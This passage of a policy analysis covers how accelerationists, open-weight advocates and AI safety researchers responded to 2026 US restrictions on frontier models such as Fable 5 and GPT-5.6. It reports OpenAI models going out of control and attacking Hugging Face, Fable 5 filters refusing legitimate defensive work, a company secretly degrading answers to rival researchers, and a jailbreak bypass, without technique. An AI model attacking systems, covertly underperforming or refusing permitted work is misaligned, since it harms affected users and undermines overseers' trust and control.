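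Transformer draws a harsher lesson, that accelerationists lost the argument because they had denied that models would become dangerous enough to need regulation. This is a reasonable criticism of Sacks, who used to complain of a "doomer industrial complex", but not of Ball. Ball writes that he warned about catastrophic risks while he worked in the White House, and that the administration was unprepared because officials and outside allies played those risks down. He objects to secret standards and inexperienced officials, and that objection would hold even if Mythos were as dangerous as anyone feared.

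### Two accounts of the Fable 5 shutdown

After the Fable directive of 12 June, Sacks published an account of the dispute that he said was based on conversations with people inside and outside government. The blogger thezvi reproduced it along with Anthropic's statement, which differs from Sacks's account on nearly every important point.

| | Sacks | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How serious was the bypass? | It risked exposing Mythos's hacking abilities to people who should not have them. | It revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. |
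| What did officials ask for first? | They asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused. | The statement mentions no such request. It says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. |
| What standard should apply? | The company must repair any vulnerability, "big or small". | No developer can prevent every bypass, and such a standard would halt new releases across the industry. |
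| What would end the shutdown? | Anthropic fixes the problem and Fable returns to general release. | Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. |

As thezvi noticed, Sacks's account leaves unclear what officials asked Amodei to do. If they wanted him to block one known technique and he refused, the government tried a milder remedy before it turned to export controls. But they may have wanted a guarantee that nobody would find another bypass of the same kind, which he could not have given.

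Later events partly support Sacks. Anthropic trained a filter against the technique, and Commerce lifted the controls, much as he had said it would. But Anthropic also had to make promises unrelated to the repair. Sacks's standard is hard to defend on its own terms, because the government did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and thezvi say could find the same flaws.

Sacks's defence of the directive is in tension with his telephone call to Trump three weeks earlier, when he warned against de facto licensing. He could reply, correctly, that recalling a defective product is different from approving every product in advance, and many industries have recalls without prior approval. But a recall normally follows a published safety standard, and Commerce had none for jailbreaks.

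He also argued that Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing Mythos as a cyberweapon and asking for regulation. Many people on X agreed. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it. Anthropic's language may help explain why officials were alarmed, but it doesn't justify what they did. Anthropic had asked for a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, so it can consistently object to an unexplained letter on a Friday evening.

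Other opponents of regulation rejected the argument too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, has strongly criticised Anthropic for inviting controls on frontier models, but he called the directive "truly outrageous" and urged people to judge it on its merits instead of enjoying the payback. He said in R Street's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Sacks denied any link with the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

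According to Ball, Andreessen took the opposite view from Thierer and called the controls "based", an internet term of approval. Ball was furious, pointing out that Andreessen had treated Biden's much milder reporting requirement as an existential threat to American AI. He asked Andreessen to say plainly whether he supported export controls on model weights, but his follow-up suggests that he did not get a clear answer.

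### Why was there so little protest over GPT-5.6?

The best-known supporters of e/acc said little about OpenAI's announcement of 26 June, and dislike of Anthropic could not so easily explain this reaction. The government was now reportedly approving OpenAI's customers one at a time, which is close to what e/acc had been warning about since 2023. Three days later, Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, described the response as "crickets from Marc and Ben", meaning Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* recalls that Andreessen had once said Biden's approach would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". Yet Biden's order had only required companies to report to the government.

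Some people did protest, but the famous investors were not among them. Ball published his essay on the day OpenAI announced the preview, and argued that giving only powerful organisations access to the best models was inconsistent with a democratic republic. But he supports transparency laws and independent audits for AI companies, so he is not a typical accelerationist. Thierer's protests were about Fable 5, and Loesel had written in May, before either intervention. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* treated the episode as a disaster that e/acc had brought on itself by supporting Trump. The movement is largely on social media, so its members may also have complained in posts that no journalist reported.

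Ball's essay says that Andreessen did respond to the controls, but that he directed his anger at the people who had warned about AI's dangers, rather than at the officials who imposed the controls. He blamed those people for the government's reaction. Ball disagrees, because he thinks officials were responding to what the models could do.

Loyalty to the administration is one possible reason, and Andreessen had a lot to lose. He sits on the president's science and technology council and on a Pentagon advisory body. Bloomberg reported in February that White House officials call his firm first when considering AI policy, according to Spider's Web. A former official said the firm's chief lobbyist effectively had a veto, which the White House denies. Masnick concludes that access was what Andreessen and Horowitz wanted from Trump all along, citing how much of a 2024 podcast they spent complaining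 that Biden would not meet them.

The calls to Trump in May complicate this explanation, because they show that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg were willing to oppose a White House policy privately. People who can reach the president have less need to complain on X, so their public silence is weak evidence that they approved. No public evidence shows whether Andreessen lobbied privately over GPT-5.6. Access could still help explain why he was so much louder about Biden, who never met him, although Biden's chief of staff and other senior officials did.

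In the same 2024 podcast, Horowitz argued that the government should regulate AI when "things start happening that do need regulation", and compared earlier action to banning cars because someone might one day build one that nobody could control. This could make the pair's position more consistent, because Mythos might justify controls in 2026 that would have been premature in 2023. That is a respectable position, but someone who held it would have to say that the danger had now arrived, and it is odd to do that by blaming the people who predicted it.

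Hostility to Anthropic explains the pleasure some people took in the Fable directive. Sacks had called the company "woke" and accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. That hostility explains less about the reaction to GPT-5.6, unless accelerationists saw OpenAI the same way. Some may have, since Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023 and OpenAI had supported the May draft. By September, Sacks was attacking both companies together.

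Others may have expected the restriction to end soon. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the long-term default. That expectation proved correct for GPT-5.6. The government approved its general release in July with no published safety standard, contrary to Ball's prediction that it would refuse every general release until it had a standard. But no prominent accelerationist is on record as giving this reason for staying quiet, and the end of one preview would not prevent a later administration from using the same power, which had worried Sacks in May. For Andreessen, at least, access to the White House is a more convincing explanation.

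### Pacing and the accord

On 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. Sacks, who now chairs the president's science and technology council, replied the next day that they should "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He said they did not need an approval process, a suspension of antitrust law or outside evaluators to police weaker competitors. He argued that companies already had good reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and courts could make a developer pay for a damaging cyberattack. If the two companies demanded regulation before they would slow down, he would take it as another attempt at regulatory capture "or an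 election-season psyop".

Part of this is persuasive. A company that believes its next model is too dangerous to build doesn't need anyone's permission to stop. But each company may be willing to slow down only if the other does. Sacks seems to recognise this, because he says that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies to *agree* not to build it. But antitrust law may forbid two dominant competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and Sacks mocks the companies for wanting protection from that law.

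His allies also undercut the claim that the two companies control the pace. Townhall praises his post and then calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. PJ Media, which concedes that AI may need some regulation, says that AI companies have no "moat" because customers can easily switch or build their own systems. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI could lose business to competitors if they slowed down. Sacks's reliance on lawsuits has a different weakness. Liability works when a company can pay for the harm afterwards, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out in arguing for licensing.

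Musk, who had lobbied against the May order, echoed Amodei's call, according to PJ Media. The two positions are consistent, since someone can want companies to slow down without wanting officials to vet their models.

No well-known accelerationist appears to have argued publicly for or against the White House accord of 29 September. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both signed it, NDTV Profit reported, although the two men had helped to stop the order in May. The accord was easier for them to accept because it is voluntary and gives officials no power to delay a model. However, it provides for an external auditor, and two weeks earlier Sacks had complained that METR, which evaluates AI models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

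## How did open-source and open-weight advocates respond?

While accelerationists disagreed about whether officials had been right to act against Fable 5, open-source advocates asked why anyone had been able to switch it off. Anthropic could obey the 12 June directive within hours because every customer used the model through a service Anthropic controlled. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled them.

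Open-source and open-weight advocates therefore judge release controls differently from accelerationists. Faster approval would not satisfy these advocates, because they want to avoid needing permission at all, whether from an official or from a company that can change its terms.

### The lesson from Fable 5

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, criticized both Anthropic and the government. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it restricted developers from using the model to build competing language models. Ng said the company at first secretly weakened the model's answers to people who seemed to be doing such research, and began telling them only after a backlash. He thought the limits on hacking and bioweapons were justified, but he opposed the export controls. He argued that developers and foreign governments had now seen both a company and a state cut off access at short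 notice, and would look for alternatives, as China did when Washington restricted its supply of chips.

A day after the directive, Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Anthropic Fable Farce* that the episode was close to a controlled experiment, and that it showed nobody can effectively lock down advanced AI and only open, decentralised systems are safe in practice. Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a decentralised AI network, so he has an interest in that conclusion. As a dual citizen born in Brazil, he could not tell whether the order would have let him use Fable. He expected such controls to end with people uploading their passports to use the latest model.

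The facts support only part of this. The government cut off every customer's access to one of the world's most capable models in an evening, which suggests that a closed model is quite easy to restrict. Anthropic's tests of weaker models suggest that the order failed to contain the hacking ability, but even that failure wouldn't show that open models are safer.

Fortune (2026) reported on 2 July that the controls had made potential customers, especially in Europe, see a need for fall-backs, and that more American companies were talking about open models too. In late June, Mark Surman (2026) wrote in *Mozilla President* about an open-source "rebel alliance" that could break the big technology companies' hold on AI. Gordon (2026) thought in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that cheaper models from China might benefit most.

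Open weights protect the model a user already has much better than they protect access to future ones. A hospital in Lyon that runs a Chinese model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But the hospital still needs processors, which are mostly American designs, or a cloud provider that a government could pressure. It also needs someone to publish the next version, and developers may stop, either by choice or because of the export limits that China is reportedly planning. Open weights are therefore a good fallback, which is what Fortune's customers wanted, but a less certain replacement for frontier services.

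### The letter of 24 July

In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials suspected Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it theft on 21 July and said the government could impose sanctions. According to press reports, officials were also considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

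The distillation charge against Kimi K3 was disputed. Anthropic had complained to a Senate committee in June about what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models, but it accused Alibaba, not Moonshot. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, reported that several people he spoke to did not see how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5, which had been available only briefly.

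Small companies protested first. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on 22 July on behalf of 179 start-ups, which it said needed access to foreign open-weight models to stay in business. Many start-ups cannot afford to pay frontier companies for every request.

The better-known letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared two days later. It begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now runs much of the internet, and argues that the United States faces a similar choice over AI. The signatories expect open weights to help in several ways:

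- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
- Competition among developers, cloud providers and chip makers lowers costs.
- Customers can control their own data and are less likely to become locked into one supplier.
- Security researchers can examine models and fix weaknesses, and defenders can match the tools that attackers use.

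The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. It asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but concedes that the law should deal with unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models.

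The letter does not mention Kimi K3, Fable 5 or China, so it is hard to tell which restriction the companies were fighting. They may have been opposing a trade measure, such as forbidding a bank in Ohio to use a Chinese model, or a control on release, such as forbidding an American developer to publish its weights. Someone could support either without the other. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions made in the name of safety, and thought the worry reasonable after the Fable shutdown. Other commentators thought the companies were attacking a proposal that hardly anyone had made.

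The 25 initial signatories were a broad group. The interests in the last column are inferences from what each of them does.

| Initial signatories | What they do | How open models may help them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dell Technologies, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia | Sell chips, servers or cloud computing | More organisations running models means more demand for hardware and hosting. |
| Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Develop models, including open ones | Restrictions could delay or stop their releases. |
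| Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Use AI in their products or operations | They get cheaper models and a choice of suppliers. |
| American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups or lobby for them | Start-ups can build on models they could not afford to train. |
| Arena, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Compare or host models, or support open software | Openness is central to their work. |

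OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's initial signatories. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI signed almost immediately after the letter came out, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published on 25 July, lists it among 32 signatories. Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed over the same weekend, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's website now lists more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, which like Google is a major investor in Anthropic.

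OpenAI may have signed the letter without changing its position, though its signature looks like a sudden conversion. Its spokesperson had told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and had asked for a national framework to evaluate new models. The letter is compatible with such a framework. The following week, Altman told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, although the "right version matters a lot". In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi concluded from the late signatures that signing the letter had no downside for a company.

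### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was then the only leading American developer that had not signed. According to The Next Web, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic would not stop until it had "kneecapped" open source. The investor Bill Gurley attributed the company's reluctance to sign to its business model. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

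Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights or whether American companies use them. He also fears that criminals will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wrote that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

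He proposed tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but not about safety. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. For example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

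Days earlier, Hugging Face had given an example in favour of open-weight models. In July, OpenAI models that had gone out of control attacked the platform. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, whose filters failed to identify the work as defensive. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to a report also published by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

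This is a good argument for giving defenders models that will not refuse them in an emergency, but a weaker one for giving everyone such models, because attackers can download them too. Anthropic could also have solved this problem by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing its filters for them, as it did for its Glasswing partners. Neither example shows whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall. The answer may differ between hacking and biology, because software makers can sometimes fix a flaw in days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer.

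Masnick was not persuaded by Amodei's explanation. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he argued that Anthropic opposed a ban while asking for measures against everything that makes open models good. He asked why anyone should also act against distillation if safety tests find dangerous abilities wherever they come from, and answered that doing so would hold back cheaper competitors. He also expected mandatory testing to become a box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies could afford.

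Amodei's text answers his question about distillation. An American test can catch a dangerous model before its release, but it cannot stop the Chinese military from using a distilled model that nobody releases. Amodei's proposal is aimed at that danger and could make sense even if every public model were tested. Masnick is right that the proposal would also protect Anthropic's revenue. It could also restrict legitimate research, unless the law separated mass extraction through fake accounts from the ordinary uses defended in the letter.

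Masnick's worry about the cost of testing depends on the threshold. Amodei's exemption would protect most small developers at first, but fewer of them as models improved, unless the government raised the threshold. A company that gives its weights away also has less income from the model to pay for tests.

Anthropic's position has a larger gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that Amodei praised open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei did not say what should happen then. He left testing to determine whether the risk was real and whether developers could reduce it. If tests found a real risk that developers could not reduce, his policy would stop the publication of the best open models, even though it would not ban open weights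 as a category.

### Can any rule cover open weights?

Many advocates reject even mild rules because they fear that any law covering open weights would give officials a way to end them. According to thezvi, an early critic of the proposed FRONTIER Act conceded that it would not kill open source but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in late July, raises the same fear. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. As drafted, it covers only models that a company hosts, so open weights are exempt. If Congress later removed the exemption, developers of open models could not comply and would have to stop publishing.

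thezvi replies that advocates are asking for two incompatible things. A law cannot let anyone publish any model at all, provided it is open, and also deal with catastrophic risks. If a model would help thousands of people carry out serious attacks, either the law allows someone to stop its publication or it doesn't. He adds that a government determined to suppress open models already has other tools, so defeating a modest bill would not protect them.

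His logic is sound, but it refutes only a demand for complete immunity. The July letter opposes "premature" restrictions, which implies that some later restriction might be justified. The signatories never say what evidence would make a restriction timely. That omission made it easy for companies with different views, including OpenAI, to sign the letter.

The fear of a hidden ban is also partly correct. Suppose a closed model and an open one both fail the same test for hacking ability. The closed model's developer can add filters, restrict access to verified users and try again, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The open model's developer can add filters too, but users can remove them. So a rule that treats the two models identically will stop the open one more often, even if the officials who apply it have nothing against openness. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sensibly recommends regulating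 capability and risk instead of openness alone, but rules written that way would still stop open models more often.

A narrow law could still limit which releases officials can stop. Congress could define the dangerous abilities in the statute, so that an agency could not extend it to ordinary models. It could also require officials to publish the test criteria, decide by a deadline and prove their case to a judge. Such a law would probably not affect a university releasing a translation model, but it might well stop a company from releasing the weights of something like Mythos, which is its purpose. Advocates are right that this kind of law would let officials block some open releases, but wrong that it must let them block all of them.

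The testing would be difficult. Evaluators would have to remove the model's safeguards and try to retrain it, since a determined user would do the same. They would also have to guess what people might do with it a year later, because no one could reverse a mistaken approval. Cautious officials would probably block some harmless models. Developers could reduce this problem with better training methods, such as leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Hacking is harder to leave out because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Amodei also mentions work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training that might make open models safer.

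A more serious objection is that an American law could stop Meta from publishing a model, but not a foreign developer like Moonshot. The government could order American platforms to remove Moonshot's weights, but criminals could download them elsewhere. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes that China would cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. Until then, a strict American rule might mainly hold back American open models, and the July letter's warning about innovation moving overseas would be correct. thezvi's point about incompatible demands does not answer this objection, because a country can be right that a model is dangerous and still have no useful way to keep it from people who would attack its citizens.

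Alexander would rather wait than ban open weights now. He does not expect them to last in the long term, but he thinks a pre-emptive ban would use up all the political goodwill of people worried about AI, and would fail anyway. Governments usually respond strongly after a disaster, and he expects the first serious attacks with open models to be limited ones, after which the government would act. This is plausible for hacking but, as Alexander partly admits, a bigger gamble for biology, because biological attacks are rare and there might be no small one to serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack would also come too late for the model that the attacker used.

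### What the advocates want

Researchers want open weights because they need to look inside a model and change it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A possible compromise, which thezvi credits to Neil Chowdhury, would give selected researchers full access to a model's internals without putting its weights online. This could work for a safety laboratory with good security, but it would be less useful to a graduate student who wasn't selected or a scientist trying to check someone else's published result. The weights could also leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did in 2023, soon after the company began sharing them with researchers.

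Businesses want lower prices and more control over their suppliers. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in July that the frontier companies' practice of charging by the amount of text processed had "gone completely wrong". AI Central notes that Palantir was then expanding a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies. Economists say that a company profits when the products people use alongside its own become cheap, so free models help companies that sell chips or cloud computing. thezvi quotes several people who were amused that Microsoft and Nvidia, which keep much of their own software closed, warned about dependence on a single supplier.

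Nvidia's patriotic language also doesn't fully match its interests, since its chips can run models from either country. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Xi Jinping was making a similar case for openness from Beijing, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called Chinese open models "excellent". These interests make the number of signatures poor evidence of what would be good for the public, but they don't make the letter's arguments wrong, and Anthropic's proposals suit Anthropic equally well.

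A third motive is a libertarian dislike of concentrated power. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, describes this motive sympathetically, comparing people who own their AI to free farmers and people who rent it from a company to serfs. Masnick wants to avoid depending on a few giant companies for the "brains" of everyday tools. Some cryptocurrency investors want to go beyond open weights. Jake Brukhman, founder of the investment firm CoinFund, thought the Fable order strengthened the case for decentralised networks, according to Stephanie's *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk*. One such project, Pluralis, is exploring a way to split a model's weights among many participants, so that they would own it jointly.

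Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose newsletter *Interconnects* is among the letter's later signatories, is more concerned about who will pay for open models. Since 2025 he has campaigned for more American investment in them, because he fears that researchers and companies around the world will otherwise build on Chinese ones. On this view, even defeating regulation completely would not be enough, because a right to publish frontier weights is of little use if no American company can afford to train a frontier model and give it away. Restricting Chinese models would not solve the problem either, since it would remove them without funding American replacements.

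The administration may have accepted part of this argument. thezvi quotes a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several AI companies in July to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's. Subsidies would please the chip makers and the researchers but would not address the misuse that worries Amodei.

No major signatory appears to have publicly changed its position on open weights since September. Signing the White House accord did not require Meta or xAI to weaken their support for the July letter.

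## How did the AI safety community respond?

AI safety advocates had spent years asking for outside testing of dangerous models, and many wanted the government to be able to block a release. When officials began to use something like that power in June 2026, the community split. Some members saw Trump's executive order as proof that they had been right. Many condemned the Fable 5 shutdown ten days later, but a few welcomed anything that hindered the industry. Others feared that the government had hurt the company they trusted most.

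### The June order as vindication

The newsletter Transformer, which favours regulating frontier AI, welcomed the order and concluded that "you can't not regulate AI." It argued that the case for regulation had always rested on the prediction that models would become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that governments would then have to deal with them. Mythos reached that point in April. By June President Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office, was setting up his own testing scheme.

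It also cautioned that Trump could change his mind, that the details could turn out too weak or too strict, and that a scheme testing only for hacking would soon need a counterpart for biological weapons.

These reservations considerably weaken the vindication. The order confirmed that even a hostile government would act once models could do serious damage. It was much weaker evidence that government action would reduce the dangers the community worries about most, because a test of hacking ability is not designed to detect whether a model could help engineer a virus or escape human control.

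### Objections to the Fable 5 shutdown

After the 12 June directive, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a licensing regime might be necessary, since private companies should not decide what risks society bears. But it called what the administration had created "the worst version of one". Officials had relied on no formal test or agreed threshold, and had stretched export law instead of asking Congress for a new power. They had also acted after customers began to use the model, and their earlier quarrel with Anthropic made their motives hard to judge.

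Transformer's two positions are consistent. The order at least set out a written procedure, and the directive followed none.

Two weeks later, when officials restricted GPT-5.6, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) came to a similar view in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. He was glad that the government had given up its policy of doing nothing, but he called secret, improvised White House decisions about who gets the best models "maximally Not The Way". He expected something more formal within months and wanted people to start work on a law at once because he thought Congress would be slow. He also blamed the situation on years of failure to lay the groundwork for a better process.

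Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself, but thezvi replied that a person who complains their house is cold can still object when someone burns it down.

Some AI company staff took the same middle position. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon thought federal attention to frontier models was good but the procedure was wrong. After the Fable directive, he joked that people would soon be able to "think superhuman thoughts" only in America.

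### Approval, and alarm for Anthropic

On online forums used by many safety researchers, a few commenters welcomed the directive. One lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe because a government had shown that it would take a frontier model offline at short notice, and the company had obeyed. If governments did this repeatedly, to every developer, companies would have less to gain from building more powerful models. Another commenter hoped that the government would stifle the industry by trying to nationalise it.

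The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggested that a government willing to block models for their hacking abilities might also forbid other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development.

The first commenter later added that the directive would make a catastrophe more likely if it was only a grudge against Anthropic and OpenAI was not treated similarly. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 partly addressed this concern. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher whom thezvi quoted, called them "decent evidence" that the government had not just been targeting Anthropic.

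The economic argument has held up less well because it depends on lasting restrictions. The public got Fable 5 back after 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors evidently did not expect officials to keep the company's best models off the market.

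A forum post written about two weeks into the shutdown was much more pessimistic, although its author labelled it low-confidence. It started from a common hope in the community that a safety-minded company will get ahead of its competitors and use its lead to slow down when AI starts to automate AI research. Fable 5 seemed to have given Anthropic that lead. The directive then took the model away from the company's customers and its own foreign researchers because of a weakness that the author believed competing models shared. In the author's view, the government had slowed down the one developer that might have used extra time well.

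The damage was smaller than the author feared, since Commerce soon lifted the controls. The hope also looks doubtful. Anthropic had written in its 4 June essay "When AI builds itself" that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. But according to the Center for AI Safety, the company indicated that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. If Anthropic will slow down only when its competitors do, its lead helps the safety community less than the post assumed.

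### Does a bad control lead to a better one?

Much of this disagreement comes from different guesses about what happens after a government makes a bad rule. People who welcomed the directive cared more about the precedent than the design. Officials had gone further than most safety advocates had dared to propose, so supporters expected that such measures would be harder to dismiss as politically impossible and that a later government could do the same thing properly.

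Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst, gave a reason to expect the opposite. In a post that thezvi quoted, he called the directive "a very good version of a very bad thing" because officials had restricted access in such an ill-conceived, legally doubtful and expensive way that the policy would probably "go down in flames eventually". Leicht dislikes such restrictions, so he saw this as good news. But people who want a lasting power to block dangerous models have reason to worry that a failed first attempt could discredit the idea.

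So far neither guess has been very accurate. The controls on Fable 5 ended quickly, but officials then restricted GPT-5.6 and wrote a general framework, so the government did not lose this power. However, they kept the framework secret, which is not the improvement the optimists expected. The public has not turned against regulation either. After the November elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cited a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Most people probably never formed an opinion about an export-control letter, so the episode may have influenced the public less, in either direction, than both sides expected.

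### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July, AI company employees raised a different problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They said their employers were getting close to using AI to build more powerful AI with little human help. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face the week before.

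The signatories warned that once AI research is automated, AI might improve faster than anyone can understand or control. Society might then need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In an open letter, frontier AI lab employees asked for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development if the world needs to, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He called it the most important open letter in years. Many people misread it as a request to slow down now. Gold (2026), for example, reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government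 to slow the pace of development.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the number of signatures on the first evening. The total had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the letter the next day, and more than 1,300 by August, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The names included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Andrew Trask counted the signatures from the three largest groups on 28 July and compared them with the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn:

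| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures and headcount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of 10,473 |
| Google/DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of 10,219 |

The low percentages are a poor guide to researchers' opinions because the headcounts presumably include sales and office staff. As thezvi noted, far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, and xAI was conspicuously missing.

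Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI was more guarded, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if acceleration became high enough. Google did not endorse it but said it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment to CNN.

The signatories held different views on whether and how to slow AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. His colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Dean Ball, who had attacked the June order as the start of a licensing regime,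 also signed. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

People with such different views could all sign the letter because it left the hardest questions open. Like the open-weights letter four days earlier, it did not specify what evidence would justify action. It also did not settle who would decide.

The letter mentions existing work to monitor model releases as something to build on. Release control, however, determines when people outside a company can use a finished model, whereas pacing would govern how quickly the company develops new models and how much of that work it hands over to AI. The government could keep a model from the public for months while its developer used it every day to build a successor. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, had made this complaint about the GPT-5.6 restrictions in June,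 when he denied that they were "a victory for safety". A government could also do the reverse, limiting a model's use in AI research while letting everyone else buy it.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to make the idea more definite. With colleagues, they suggested in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* setting thresholds at which automated research would probably pose severe risks. The government would give companies that crossed one incentives to move resources from their riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They found good evidence that companies were quickly automating their research, but weaker evidence about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They were not sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides, so they recommended only preparations that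 would be cheap or useful anyway.

### Amodei's September essay

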